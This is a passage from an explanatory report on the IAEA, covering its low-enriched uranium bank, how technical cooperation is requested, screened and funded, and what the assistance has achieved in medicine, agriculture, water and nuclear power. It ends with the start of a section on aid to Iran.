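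Russia set up a comparable reserve before the IAEA did. It keeps a guaranteed stock of low-enriched uranium at its International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk, Siberia, under an arrangement that the IAEA approved. Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reports that the center and the reserve were already operating when the IAEA's bank was in its early stages, and that only a few of the many proposals for assured supply had gained much momentum. The Russian reserve still leaves buyers dependent on one supplier government, which some of them want to avoid.

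### How a state would withdraw fuel

A state can buy from the LEU Bank only when exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and it cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. It does not qualify merely because it finds the market price too high. In the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, described the bank's purpose as cover against an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption".

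The remaining tests concern safeguards. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium from the bank. This excludes India, Israel and Pakistan, which have only item-specific agreements. The Agency's latest annual safeguards report must have found no diversion of the state's declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards problem in that state. The rules do not require an Additional Protocol.

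The bank's conditions are thus stricter than the Statute's. In 1956 states would have been unlikely to accept a requirement for comprehensive safeguards, but by 2010 nearly every non-nuclear-weapon state was already obliged to accept them, so the condition added no new obligation for most potential customers.

The steps of a withdrawal, as the IAEA describes them, are as follows:

1. The state asks the Agency for uranium.
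2. The Director General determines whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed.
3. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
4. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, which leave by train for a facility that can turn the uranium into fuel.

The state may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the Agency specifically agrees.

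The Board approved the criteria in advance and does not vote on each request, which makes it harder for governments to block a customer they dislike. They still have some influence, because a state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it.

No state appears to have drawn on the bank. It still held 90 tonnes when Rafael Grossi toured the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation*. That does not prove the bank has gone unused, since any customer would have had to pay to refill it. But the Agency also speaks of deliveries only as something it must be ready for. It has to recertify the cylinders at set intervals to keep them fit for international transport.

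### Would assured fuel cost states the right to enrich?

Many developing states feared that others would use a fuel guarantee as an argument against letting them make their own. If any country in good standing could get low-enriched uranium from the Agency, a government that still wanted an enrichment plant would look as if it wanted a bomb. Exporters might later sell only to countries that gave up enrichment. States that already had plants would keep them, adding to the NPT's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons a second one between countries that make fuel and countries that may only buy it.

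The suppliers' earlier conduct made this fear reasonable. Their 1977 guidelines had cut off sales of enrichment technology to NPT parties as well as non-parties, and some parties held that this violated Article IV. The bank's sponsors replied that it "does not affect the rights" of members to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities, in the words of an IAEA announcement reported by The Astana Times. They also promised it would not distort the commercial market.

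The eligibility rules support the sponsors' position, because none requires a state to renounce enrichment. A country could build a centrifuge plant and still qualify. The promise about the market also supports it, since a bank that charges the full cost of replacement does not undercut anyone who wants to produce fuel. But the Agency controls only its own rules, and it cannot stop an exporting government from citing the bank when pressing a customer not to enrich. For governments worried about proliferation, much of the appeal of such schemes was that they might reduce the incentive to build enrichment plants.

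### What an unused reserve can do

The bank works like insurance, so the lack of withdrawals does not show that it has failed. It might discourage a government from building an expensive enrichment plant as protection against a supply cut-off, or persuade a supplier that a cut-off isn't worth the trouble. Either effect would leave little evidence. Fuel has also been easy to buy for most of the time since the 1980s, so a country that chose not to enrich may have done so simply because buying was cheaper.

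The reserve is also small. It could keep one large reactor running for about three years, long enough to find another supplier, but a country with twelve such reactors would use the same amount in about three months. It is therefore most useful to countries with one or two reactors, which have the weakest economic case for building an enrichment plant.

The bank also does not cover the whole supply chain. It stores uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must convert to oxide, press into pellets and build into assemblies that fit the particular reactor. A government that has cut off a customer's uranium may control that factory as well. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the cylinders must cross a neighbour's territory. The IAEA therefore signed a transit agreement with Russia, so a customer in a dispute with Moscow might have trouble with both the route from Oskemen and the reserve at Angarsk.

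The safeguards conditions limit the bank more fundamentally. Exporters are most likely to cut off a state whose nuclear activities they distrust, and that state will often have a safeguards case before the Board, which disqualifies it from using the bank. The bank can help a state that complies with its safeguards obligations but loses its supply over an unrelated political dispute. It can also weaken the argument that a country needs its own enrichment because suppliers are unreliable, though not for a government in Iran's position, which could not use the bank while its case was open. An offer of reactor fuel would not deter a government that has decided to build a bomb.

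The donors' money should last until about 2029 if the ten years it covers run from the first delivery. Members will then have to decide who pays to maintain the stock, since customers pay only when they withdraw uranium.

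## How is technical assistance chosen and paid for?

A handful of donors paid for the fuel bank, which was a single large purchase. Most of the Agency's help is smaller and more routine, and comes through the technical cooperation (TC) programme, which provides training, equipment and advice rather than cash. The programme had about €135 million available in 2024.

### From request to delivery

The Board approved the rules for this assistance in February 1979. They appear in *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (IAEA, 1979), which diplomats usually cite as INFCIRC/267. The Agency's first such rules went before the General Conference in September 1960, as *Rules to Govern the Provision of Technical Assistance by the Agency* (IAEA, 1960) records. In a 2023 resolution, the General Conference still called the 1979 version the "established guidelines" for drawing up the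 programme.

Under these rules, every member may receive assistance, but most of the Agency's resources must go to developing countries. Governments define what they want, and the Agency gives help only to or through them. The rules also repeat the Statute's ban on incompatible political, economic or military conditions. Members have still cut a country off. The Agency suspended assistance to Israel in 1981 after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, according to Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*.

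Suppose a health ministry wants to open its country's first radiotherapy centre in 2028. A hospital cannot apply to the IAEA directly, so the ministry must persuade its government to make the request. Its case will be stronger if the government has already named cancer care as a priority in its Country Programme Framework, a medium-term plan that the country and the Agency agree on. Eight countries, including Brazil, Liberia and Pakistan, signed new frameworks during the September 2025 General Conference, according to the IAEA (2025).

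The government then submits a Programme Note outlining the project. In February 2026 the IAEA invited members to submit their notes for 2028–2029 by 31 May 2026, about 19 months before the first projects would start. It advised each country to plan its new national projects around the amount it had received from the Technical Cooperation Fund in the previous cycle, minus any money committed to projects that would still be running. A country that received €1 million last time and has €300,000 committed to continuing projects should plan for about €700,000 of new work. This keeps requests realistic, but a large new project such as a radiotherapy centre must usually replace other projects or be funded by an outside donor.

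The Agency's staff help the government turn the note into a full design and appraise it against the programme's quality criteria. They also agree with the government on which of its requests matter most. A committee of the Board reviews the proposed programme, and the Board approves it. In 1979 this process was annual, but the programme now runs in two-year cycles. The Director General approves fellowships and training without the Board and reports on them afterwards.

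Before any help arrives, the government must sign an agreement setting out the conditions the Statute requires, including peaceful use. The project must also follow, where relevant, the Agency's safety standards and its recommendations on protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. The Agency can then buy the equipment, train the centre's staff abroad and send a medical physicist to advise on the building.

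Much of the programme consists of courses that several countries attend together. The IAEA's *Interregional Training Course on Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026) announced one in Beijing on 14–18 September for countries introducing nuclear power. Assistance can therefore also teach officials how to meet their safeguards obligations.

The Director General may modify a project at the government's request as long as its main objective stays the same, but any change to a project that requires safeguards must go back to the Board. The Director General may cancel a project if nobody has committed its money within two years. The 1979 rules also let the Board set aside up to 2.5 per cent of each year's funds for late requests.

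The Board reviews the assistance every year. In June 2026 it discussed the Technical Cooperation Report for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The Agency's published statistics count the experts it sent and the people it trained, but they do not measure whether patients were treated or harvests improved. Donors have pressed for better evidence of results. Australia, in a statement published by its Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, called for more efficient, "results-based" delivery and for a larger share of the Fund to go to the least developed countries and small island states.

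### Screening for sensitive technology

Staff also check every request for equipment or experts to see whether the project might need safeguards. The Board adopted this procedure in September 1977, and INFCIRC/267 includes it as an annex. The procedure partly closed the gap officials had left by exempting most technical assistance from safeguards.

The check has up to four steps:

1. Staff decide whether the request concerns a "sensitive technological area". There are four of these: uranium enrichment, reprocessing, the production of heavy water, and the handling of plutonium, including the manufacture of plutonium fuel. (Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so a country can make plutonium without enriching anything.)
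2. If it does, they judge whether the Agency's help would make a "substantial contribution" to the project.
3. If it would, they check whether the country already has a suitable safeguards agreement covering the activity.
4. If it has none, the country must conclude one before the Agency delivers the assistance.

The radiotherapy centre would pass at the first step. A request for equipment to handle plutonium would need further review, and the Director General would have to point it out to the Board. The Board also decides the case if the staff and the government disagree.

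The procedure leaves much to judgement. The Board did not define a "substantial contribution", and the annex says precise thresholds are hard to set. Staff must weigh what information the Agency would transfer, how important the equipment is, and the size and nature of the project.

The steps determine whether inspectors must follow the assistance, not whether the Agency should refuse it. A separate principle excludes any use that "could contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons", such as research on an explosive device. A government with such a purpose is unlikely to state it in its request, so staff would have to infer it from other evidence. The procedure also does not require a new agreement with a state that already has comprehensive safeguards, so that state's assisted projects are only as well safeguarded as the rest of its nuclear programme.

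The rules are also much stricter about equipment than about knowledge. They do not require safeguards on published information, conferences or training courses. Fellowships and scientific visits are normally exempt too, although staff must tell the Board if the training adds up to a substantial contribution to a sensitive project. The difference is understandable, because inspectors can count fuel rods but cannot verify how engineers use their training. Still, a few well-trained engineers may help a weapons programme more than a piece of laboratory equipment would. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, questioned the oversight of the whole technical assistance programme.

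### Who pays, and how much

The Technical Cooperation Fund pays for most of the assistance, while the regular budget pays for managing it. The General Conference sets a target for the Fund on the Board's recommendation. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set the 2025 target at €98 million, as the Board had recommended in June 2023.

Each member has an indicative share of the target, based on a scale that mainly reflects its ability to pay. Canada's rate in 2024 was 2.528 per cent and the target was €96 million, so its share was:

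0.02528 × €96,000,000 = €2,426,880

Canada paid exactly that amount, according to the supplement to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). For 2026 it set aside 3.93 million Canadian dollars, which Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* lists as a "voluntary assessed contribution". It is assessed because the Agency calculates what each member ought to give, and voluntary because the member decides whether to give it.

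The rate of attainment is the amount members have paid divided by the target. In 2024 they paid €91.2 million, or 95 per cent of the target. The United States had the largest share of the target, €24 million, and paid €23.7 million of it. China paid €13.9 million and Japan €7.4 million, so these three countries provided about half of the money paid.

Of the 177 members with a share that year, 111 paid it in full or gave more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Cameroon gave more than five times its share. Most of the 50 that paid nothing were small or poor countries with tiny shares, such as Afghanistan's €5,760. Five larger non-payers, Spain, Chile, Iran, New Zealand and Colombia, had shares totalling €3.2 million, of which Spain's was almost €2 million. The whole shortfall was €4.8 million.

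Recipients also pay national participation costs, equal to 5 per cent of their national programme. For a small country this can be much more than its share of the Fund. In 2024 Botswana's share was €13,440, and it paid €76,391 in participation costs. Some countries fall behind on these payments. Albania owed €71,812 at the end of 2024, nearly all of it from earlier years. North Korea, which left the Agency three decades ago, still owes 39,712 US dollars under an older system of charges.

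The table shows the TC programme's main sources of money, in millions of euros. "Earmarked money" means extrabudgetary contributions, which the contributor assigns to particular projects or purposes. The totals also include participation costs, gifts in kind and other income.

| Year | Fund target | Paid towards target | Rate of attainment | Earmarked money | Total available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
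| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 93.5% | 18.7 | 101.6 |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 92.6% | 17.2 | 100.7 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.4 | 92.4% | 44.1 | 129.1 |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 97.7% | 35.6 | 129.6 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.0% | 34.1 | 135.4 |

The Fund's target grew by about 14 per cent between 2016 and 2024, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a quarter. The target was therefore lower in real terms in 2024 than in 2016, even though the Fund had more members to serve. The programme's total funding kept up with prices only because earmarked money grew so much.

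Safeguards take well over a third of the IAEA's regular budget, which received €423.3 million in compulsory contributions in 2024. That share is roughly €150 million, so assistance and inspection are fairly close in size. They differ more in how secure their funding is, because a member can lose its vote over unpaid compulsory dues but not over an unpaid share of the Technical Cooperation Fund.

### Gifts with a purpose

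Earmarked money for the programme nearly tripled between 2015 and 2024, from €11.9 million to €34.1 million. Some of it comes from governments paying towards projects in their own countries, and the rest from donors who want to support a particular activity, region or group of countries.

The best-known channel for such gifts is the Peaceful Uses Initiative. The United States launched it in May 2010 at a conference to review the NPT, pledging US$50 million over five years and asking other governments to match that amount. Donors can use the initiative to pay for projects that the Fund cannot afford and to respond quickly to emergencies unforeseen when the two-year programme was drawn up.

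These gifts must follow the same guiding principles as other assistance, including the limit to peaceful uses and the screening for sensitive technology. But under INFCIRC/267, the donor's agreement with the Agency determines which countries are eligible for the money, provided that the agreement is compatible with the Statute. A government can therefore use an earmarked gift to favour friendly countries, which the Agency could not do when spending the common Fund.

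Many projects depend on such donors. When the Board approves a project that is technically sound but has no money, the programme lists it as a "footnote-a/" project, and it waits until someone pays. In a statement of April 2025, the G-77 and China (2025) put the cost of this unfunded work at about €59 million, nearly 60 per cent of the Fund's budget for the year. (The Group of 77, or G-77, is the developing countries' main negotiating bloc at the United Nations, and China often joins its statements.)

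This figure shows a shortfall that the rate of attainment does not measure. Members negotiate the target according to what they are willing to pay, not what the projects cost, so they could meet it in full and still leave tens of millions of euros of approved work unfunded. But governments also have some reason to propose more than the Fund could ever afford, because they know that an outside donor may come forward. The unfunded list therefore probably overstates the most urgent needs.

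### "Sufficient, assured and predictable"

For years developing countries have demanded that money for the programme be "sufficient, assured and predictable". They cite the unfunded projects as evidence that it is not sufficient. It is not assured because any member may withhold its share, and it is hard to predict because the Board approves a two-year programme before members have paid for it. Safeguards funding has these problems to a much lesser degree, so developing countries believe the system favours the work richer countries care about more.

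The governments that pay most have not agreed to the obvious remedy, which is to put the whole programme into the regular budget. Contributions would then be compulsory, so a donor that disliked how the money was spent could not reduce its payment without falling into arrears. Keeping the Fund voluntary gives donors a second safeguard against spending they oppose, in addition to the two-thirds rule for financial votes in the General Conference.

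Developing countries have instead tried to tie the Fund to the regular budget, which donors cannot easily avoid paying. In February 2026 India's ambassador, speaking for the G-77 and China (2026), argued that the Fund's target should move "in tandem" with the operational regular budget, including adjustments for inflation, and should reflect the growing number of recipients. The group considers promotion, safety and safeguards equally important "pillars" of the Agency and wants the budget balanced among them.

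Such a link gives developing countries some leverage over safeguards. A government that wants a larger regular budget so that the Agency can hire more inspectors has to expect developing countries to demand a higher TC target in return. Recent figures are consistent with such a bargain. In 2024 compulsory contributions rose by 2 per cent and the TC target by 2.5 per cent, while the draft budget for 2027 held both the regular budget and the target flat. These figures do not prove that governments traded one increase for the other, since governments short of money may have restrained both.

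The leverage is also weaker than it looks, because a higher target raises every member's indicative share but no member has to pay it. Donors can formally accept a link and still decide each year how much to give.

### Has the Agency escaped the cuts?

In June 2026, Di Sario reported in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* that the Agency had so far avoided the sharp funding cuts that hit other international organisations. Some observers credited President Donald Trump's support for nuclear energy and Grossi's contacts in Trump's circle. But staff told Di Sario that funding had fallen in real terms.

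The Agency's accounts and budget papers support both statements, with one qualification. Its total revenue in 2024 was €724.1 million, only 1.9 per cent less than the year before. Compulsory contributions rose, but voluntary contributions of money across the whole Agency fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 per cent. Assistance depends most on voluntary money, but the TC programme avoided the drop. The amount paid towards the Fund's target barely changed, and earmarked money for the programme rose by about €3 million.

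The regular budget has tightened since then. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025* kept to "zero real growth", meaning the budget rises only enough to cover inflation. The draft for 2027 is stricter and proposes zero nominal growth, which would keep the budget at the same number of euros regardless of inflation. The G-77 and China called this "another reduction of 3.8% per annum" and said both the regular budget and the Fund were already smaller than the Agency needed.

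The Fund's target has also stopped growing. It was €98 million for both 2025 and 2026, and the draft budget proposed the same figure for 2027. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, that amount will buy about 4 per cent less in 2027 than it did in 2025. The number of members sharing the money is still rising.

The largest risk is that the United States will cut its contribution, since it has a quarter of the shares. In September 2025 it raised the possibility of reducing its funding while lobbying against an Iranian draft resolution on attacks on nuclear sites. According to Western diplomats quoted by Naharnet, the threat would apply if the General Conference adopted the resolution and the Agency moved to curtail Israel's rights. Iran withdrew the draft. The episode shows why developing countries want assured funding, since a dispute over a military strike could have reduced funding for cancer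 clinics that had nothing to do with it.

At the General Conference in September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked members to provide predictable and sustainable money through the Fund, according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026). But members failed to agree on any of the five resolutions that traditionally guide the staff's work, including the one on technical cooperation, according to *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quoted Russia's mission in Vienna.

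Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, called this the second failure in a row and a sign of crisis (Vesti Kavkaza, *Ulyanov sees alarming trends of crisis nature within IAEA*). That probably overstates what happened the year before, because the 2025 Conference adopted resolutions on nuclear safety, nuclear security and nuclear science (IAEA, 2025). Ulyanov was complaining about the lack of consensus, so he may not have counted resolutions that passed by a vote.

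The missing resolution left the staff without members' usual agreed guidance on what the assistance should achieve, just as governments were preparing their projects for 2028 and 2029. Its absence does not in itself stop any project, because the Conference set the Fund's target in a separate resolution in 2024 and 2025, and the rules in INFCIRC/267 do not need renewing each year.

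## What has the assistance been used for?

The technical cooperation (TC) programme now spends far more on cancer, crops and livestock than on nuclear power. According to the IAEA, the programme spent €137.3 million in 2024, including €41.6 million on health and nutrition and €7.3 million on energy.

The early records have clearer figures for people than for money. The IAEA's *Technical Assistance Given Around the World* lists, by field, the experts the Agency sent abroad and the people it trained from 1966 to 1972. The table combines these experts and trainees and compares their distribution by field with that of spending in 2024. Because the measures differ, only the larger changes mean much.

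| Field | People, 1966 | People, 1972 | Spending, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power and fuel cycle | 19% | 22% | 5% |
| Food and agriculture | 14% | 30% | 21% |
| Health | 13% | 7% | 30% |
| Safety | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Water and environment | not separate | not separate | 7% |
| Physics and chemistry | 25% | 15% | not separate |
| Other | 24% | 17% | 22% |

In 1966 a quarter of the people worked or trained in basic physics and chemistry, unsurprisingly, since many members had no nuclear scientists. Agriculture had overtaken both by 1972. One project in Kashmir used radiation to weaken lungworm, a parasite of sheep, and make a vaccine against it. The Agency then expected "food and power" to dominate its future work, and eight of the countries it assisted already had nuclear power stations running or under construction.

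By the 1980s the programme covered a much wider range of work. Ridwan (1987), the director of the Agency's assistance division, listed that year's projects in *Technical co-operation for development*. They included 140 in crops, soils and livestock, 74 in medicine, 55 in water and more than 150 in radiation protection.

Needs also differ by region. Health took 47 per cent of spending in Africa in 2024, while safety took 27 per cent in Europe. Health, food and safety were the three largest fields in 2025, according to the EU's statement to the Board in June 2026.

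The 5 per cent for energy somewhat understates the help with nuclear power. Training for reactor staff can fall under "nuclear knowledge", which took 16 per cent of spending in 2024, and advice to reactor regulators counts as safety. The regular budget also funds a good deal of nuclear power work outside the TC programme.

### Why power lost ground

Most members could not use the reactors on the market. Grid operators usually keep any single generating unit below about a tenth of the grid's capacity, because the other power stations must make up the loss if it suddenly stops. A 600-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of around 6,000 megawatts, which few developing countries had in the 1970s. Meanwhile, manufacturers were making reactors larger to reduce the cost per unit of electricity. A country's first nuclear plant also required a very large loan, and the Agency estimated that it needed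 eight to ten years of planning.

Supplier controls narrowed the choice further. In the years after India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters agreed to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the Agency began to screen requests in these areas. But this probably explains only a small part of the change. Ordinary power reactors stayed on the market, and the early statistics have no category for enrichment or reprocessing.

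The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 did more to reduce demand. The Philippines, one of the eight countries with plans for nuclear power in the early 1970s, had just finished a 620-megawatt reactor at Bataan, but a new government took office that year and never loaded the fuel. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Kuwait and Venezuela gave up plans for their first reactors. Both accidents also increased demand for help with safety, though hospitals and factories that use radiation would have needed some of this help anyway.

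Governments' requests also moved the programme towards medicine and agriculture rather than nuclear power. A minister can open a cancer clinic or protect a cattle herd within a few years, and the Agency can pay for a useful part of that work, but it cannot pay for a power station.

### Sterile flies on Zanzibar

Tsetse flies carry parasites that cause sleeping sickness in people and a wasting disease called nagana in cattle. They are good targets for the sterile insect technique because a female usually mates only once and breeds slowly, producing a single larva every nine or ten days.

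To use the technique, workers breed the flies in a factory and expose the males to enough gamma radiation to make them sterile but leave them able to fly and mate. Aircraft then scatter the males over the infested area. A wild female that mates with one of them has no offspring. If there are 50 sterile males for every wild one, and they compete equally well, only about one female in 51 will mate with a fertile male. Each wild generation is smaller than the last, so releasing the same number of sterile males has a greater effect each time.

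The IAEA and the governments of Tanzania and Zanzibar used this method on Unguja, Zanzibar's main island. Vreysen and colleagues described the results in the *Journal of Economic Entomology* in 2000. Starting in 1988, insecticide on cattle and cloth screens reduced the fly population. Aircraft released more than 8.5 million sterile males between August 1994 and December 1997. By the last quarter of 1995, more than 70 per cent of the young females that scientists examined had lost their eggs or embryos, up from less than 25 per cent at the start of the year. The scientists caught the last wild fly in September 1996, and releases continued for about six more fly generations as a precaution.

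The rise in failed pregnancies is good evidence that the sterile males, and not just the insecticide, eliminated the population. But an island is the easiest place to do this, because few flies can arrive from outside. On the African mainland, flies can return from neighbouring areas unless a project covers the whole infested region or maintains a barrier. The Agency is now adapting the technique to mosquitoes that carry disease, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's Activities related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2025) covers this work in a separate progress report.

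### Finding the age of groundwater

Isotope hydrology uses the atoms in water to find out where the water came from and how long it has been underground. Some water molecules contain heavier forms of hydrogen or oxygen. These molecules evaporate less readily and fall sooner as rain, so rain on a high mountain contains fewer of them than rain on the coast. A hydrologist can compare water from a well with the local rain and rivers to see which feeds the well.

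Radioactive isotopes then help date the water. Tritium, a form of hydrogen, has a half-life of 12.3 years. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s put large amounts of it into rain, so a well with measurable tritium is receiving at least some recent water. Carbon-14, with a half-life of about 5,730 years, works for older water. If a quarter of the original carbon-14 remains, two half-lives have passed and the water is about 11,500 years old, before corrections for carbon dissolved from rocks.

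Scientists date the oldest water with krypton-81, which has a half-life of about 229,000 years. Sturchio and colleagues (2004) measured it in wells in Egypt's Western Desert and found that the water had been underground for between 200,000 and one million years. Rain is not replacing this water at any useful rate, so pumping depletes it. Their study was not a TC project, but the Agency has used isotopes to help Chad, Egypt, Libya and Sudan study the same aquifer, the Nubian Sandstone. In 2013 the four countries agreed on a joint programme to manage it. They learned from the dating how careful they needed to be, but it did not oblige any of them to pump less.

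### Radiotherapy and the right dose

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells by damaging their DNA. Doctors scan the patient to locate the tumour. A medical physicist then plans beams that cross at the tumour from several angles, so it receives a much higher dose than the tissue around it. Staff usually deliver the dose in small daily portions over several weeks, because healthy cells repair themselves better between sessions than most cancer cells do.

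The benefits of radiotherapy are well established. In 2011 the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group pooled 17 trials with 10,801 women who had had breast-conserving surgery. Radiotherapy cut the share whose cancer returned within ten years from 35 to 19 per cent, and deaths from breast cancer within 15 years from 25 to 21 per cent. However, these trials mostly took place in rich countries, and a hospital gets such results only if its machine delivers the planned dose, because too little lets the tumour survive and too much injures the patient.

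The IAEA and the World Health Organization have checked hospitals' radiotherapy doses by post since 1969. They send each hospital small radiation detectors, staff expose them to what they believe is a set dose, and the Agency's laboratory measures the dose the detectors received. A hospital passes if the measurement is within 5 per cent of the stated dose. *The IAEA/WHO TLD postal programme for radiotherapy hospitals* (Izewska and Andreo, 2000) reported that 65 per cent of hospitals passed on their first attempt, compared with more than 80 per cent of those that had taken part before. Hospitals that come back may already be better run, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. Even so, about a third of the newcomers were giving doses far enough off to matter, and many would not have known without an outside check.

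### What Rays of Hope and Atoms4Food have delivered

Access to cancer treatment remains very uneven. More than 20 African countries had no radiotherapy when the IAEA launched Rays of Hope, its cancer-care initiative, in Africa in 2022. The initiative helps governments buy equipment, train staff and write radiation-safety laws. It has since spread to every region, and 18 hospitals and institutes serve as "Anchor Centres" that train specialists from nearby countries. The G-77 and China (2026) reports that its members run 11 of these centres.

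The initiative has supplied mammography machines to countries in Latin America, and in 2024 it supported the training of 80 radiation-medicine professionals, according to the IAEA (2025). Malawi, Kenya and Niger, all in the initiative's first group of countries, received more technical cooperation money in 2024 than any other African countries. Malawi received €5.3 million, the most of any country, yet its budget from the common Technical Cooperation Fund was only about €350,000. The accounts do not separate cancer care from other work in each country, but amounts this large probably reflect donors' gifts for expensive equipment.

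This assistance is useful, but the problem is very large. Eighty trained professionals could staff only a handful of centres, since each needs doctors, physicists and technicians.

Atoms4Food is newer and has fewer results to report. The IAEA and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization launched it in October 2023 to help countries use nuclear techniques in crop breeding, animal health, soil and water management, and food safety. In its annual report for 2024, the IAEA called the initiative "well defined and under way". In June 2026 the G-77 and China were still looking forward to its "effective implementation". Much of this work predates the initiative. By Ridwan's count, the Agency's projects had helped developing countries release 334 improved crop varieties to farmers by 1987. Breeders had made them by irradiating plants to cause mutations and selecting the useful ones.

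### Were the benefits oversold?

The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues against this kind of promotion in *The Wretched Atom* (2021). He says American officials promised former colonies that nuclear technology would cure disease, create new foods and make deserts bloom, which was far more than it could do. He also argues that successive American governments used the offer of this technology to gain influence over other countries' weapons programmes, secure uranium and thorium, and protect American oil supplies. The recipients came to depend on foreign equipment and expertise.

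Ridwan, who ran the assistance, unintentionally supports part of this. He explained that the IAEA concentrates on particular technologies, while most UN development bodies concentrate on a sector such as farming or health. A farm ministry with a fly problem could consider traps, insecticides, new breeds of cattle or sterile flies, but the IAEA has a reason to recommend sterile flies. The best answer may be a mixture of methods, as it was on Zanzibar.

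The Agency's evaluations answer only some of Hamblin's charges. The Agency began to evaluate its projects systematically only in the early 1980s, according to the IAEA's history of the programme. An earlier survey of people trained between 1959 and 1963 found that only about 7 per cent later did work unrelated to their training. This suggests that most of the training was not wasted, but the survey relied on the trainees' own reports and did not measure what their countries gained. The count of 334 crop varieties is similarly limited, because it does not show how widely farmers grew them or whether ordinary breeding could have done as well. In June 2026 the EU noted that the Agency was working to improve its evaluations, partly by using "verifiable and transparent indicators" of results.

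Hamblin's criticism is well supported when applied to the grand promises of the 1950s, above all cheap power for poor countries. It fits radiotherapy and isotope hydrology poorly, because they do things that other methods often cannot. His claim about motives is harder to test with evaluations, because a project can benefit both the supplier and the patient. Developing countries want more of this assistance. The G-77 and China call the transfer of nuclear technology the Agency's "main statutory function", although the Statute does not rank its two aims. Their enthusiasm is evidence that the help is worth having, but it would be stronger evidence if they paid the full cost.

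### The return to nuclear power

In March 2024 the IAEA and Belgium held the first Nuclear Energy Summit in Brussels, with leaders and representatives of more than 30 countries. They promised to make it easier to finance new reactors and to extend the lives of old ones. Concerns about climate change and the supply of Russian gas had made nuclear power attractive again, and demand from data centres later added to its appeal. WAM reported that in September 2026 Grossi cited estimates that world nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, which would require average growth of a little over 3 per cent a year.

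Money had been the main obstacle for poorer countries. The World Bank had made only one loan for a nuclear power station, to Italy in 1959, but in June 2025 it dropped its refusal to finance nuclear energy and signed an agreement with the IAEA. The Agency will help the Bank build nuclear expertise, extend the lives of existing plants and speed up the development of small modular reactors. These reactors typically produce up to 300 megawatts, and companies intend to build much of each one in a factory. If a reactor should make up no more than a tenth of a grid's capacity, one of this size would need a grid of about 3,000 megawatts, which many more countries have. But few small modular reactors are operating, and nobody has yet shown that they will be cheap.

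The Agency also advises countries planning their first nuclear power station. It divides the preparation into three phases and 19 subjects, which include laws, staff, the grid, safeguards and waste. On request, it sends a team to identify what is missing. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus have started their first reactors since 2020, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye ordered theirs from Russia. Vietnam cancelled two planned plants in 2016, largely because of their cost, and revived the programme in 2024.

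Critics say this revives the old conflict between the Agency's two jobs. The Director General now campaigns for more reactors while reporting on whether governments misuse them, and each new nuclear programme adds material and trained staff that inspectors must track. Greenpeace, which protested at the Brussels summit, argues that reactors are too slow and expensive to help with climate change. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, has long argued that governments should support nuclear projects only if they make economic sense and inspectors can safeguard them effectively.

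The Agency's defenders can reply that countries will buy reactors whether or not the Agency promotes them. American officials made a similar argument in the 1950s. If so, the Agency's advice may be the best chance to get a regulator and a safeguards system working before the fuel arrives. The programme's energy spending is tiny compared with the billions that a single large reactor costs, so the Agency influences countries mostly through its advice and endorsement.

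Some recipients, however, want the Agency to promote nuclear technology without further checks. The G-77 and China told the Board in June 2026 that "nuclear safety should not hamper the promotion, transfer and utilization of nuclear technology", and that nuclear security should not be a condition of TC projects. They also objected to planning safety, security and safeguards together when designing small modular reactors. The Agency's staff had already dropped the phrase "holistic or integrated approach" for such joint planning from their safety and security reports. The staff also confirmed that "safeguards by design", or building a plant so inspectors can monitor it easily, is voluntary. A country must still send the Agency its design information early, but it need not change the design to make inspection easier.

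## What did the IAEA give to Iran, Syria, North Korea and other states under suspicion?

The IAEA has seldom ended technical cooperation with a member because it was suspected of having a weapons programme. *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that between 1958 and 1996 the Agency spent about $52 million of its roughly $800 million in assistance on seven countries that US law singled out: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria. Most of the Agency's projects were in fields such as medicine and farming, which American officials considered harmless. The disputes are about a handful of others that dealt with uranium or reactors.

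### Iran's request for help with uranium

Before anyone can enrich uranium, a chemical plant must convert purified ore into uranium hexafluoride. Similar chemistry produces uranium dioxide for reactor fuel. In 1983 experts from the Agency visited Iran's research centre at Esfahan and recommended helping the centre with both processes, according to a 2003 article by Hibbs in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*. The US government objected, and the Agency dropped the idea. The Agency's own screening might not have stopped the project, because conversion is not among the four "sensitive technological areas" that the Board listed in 1977.

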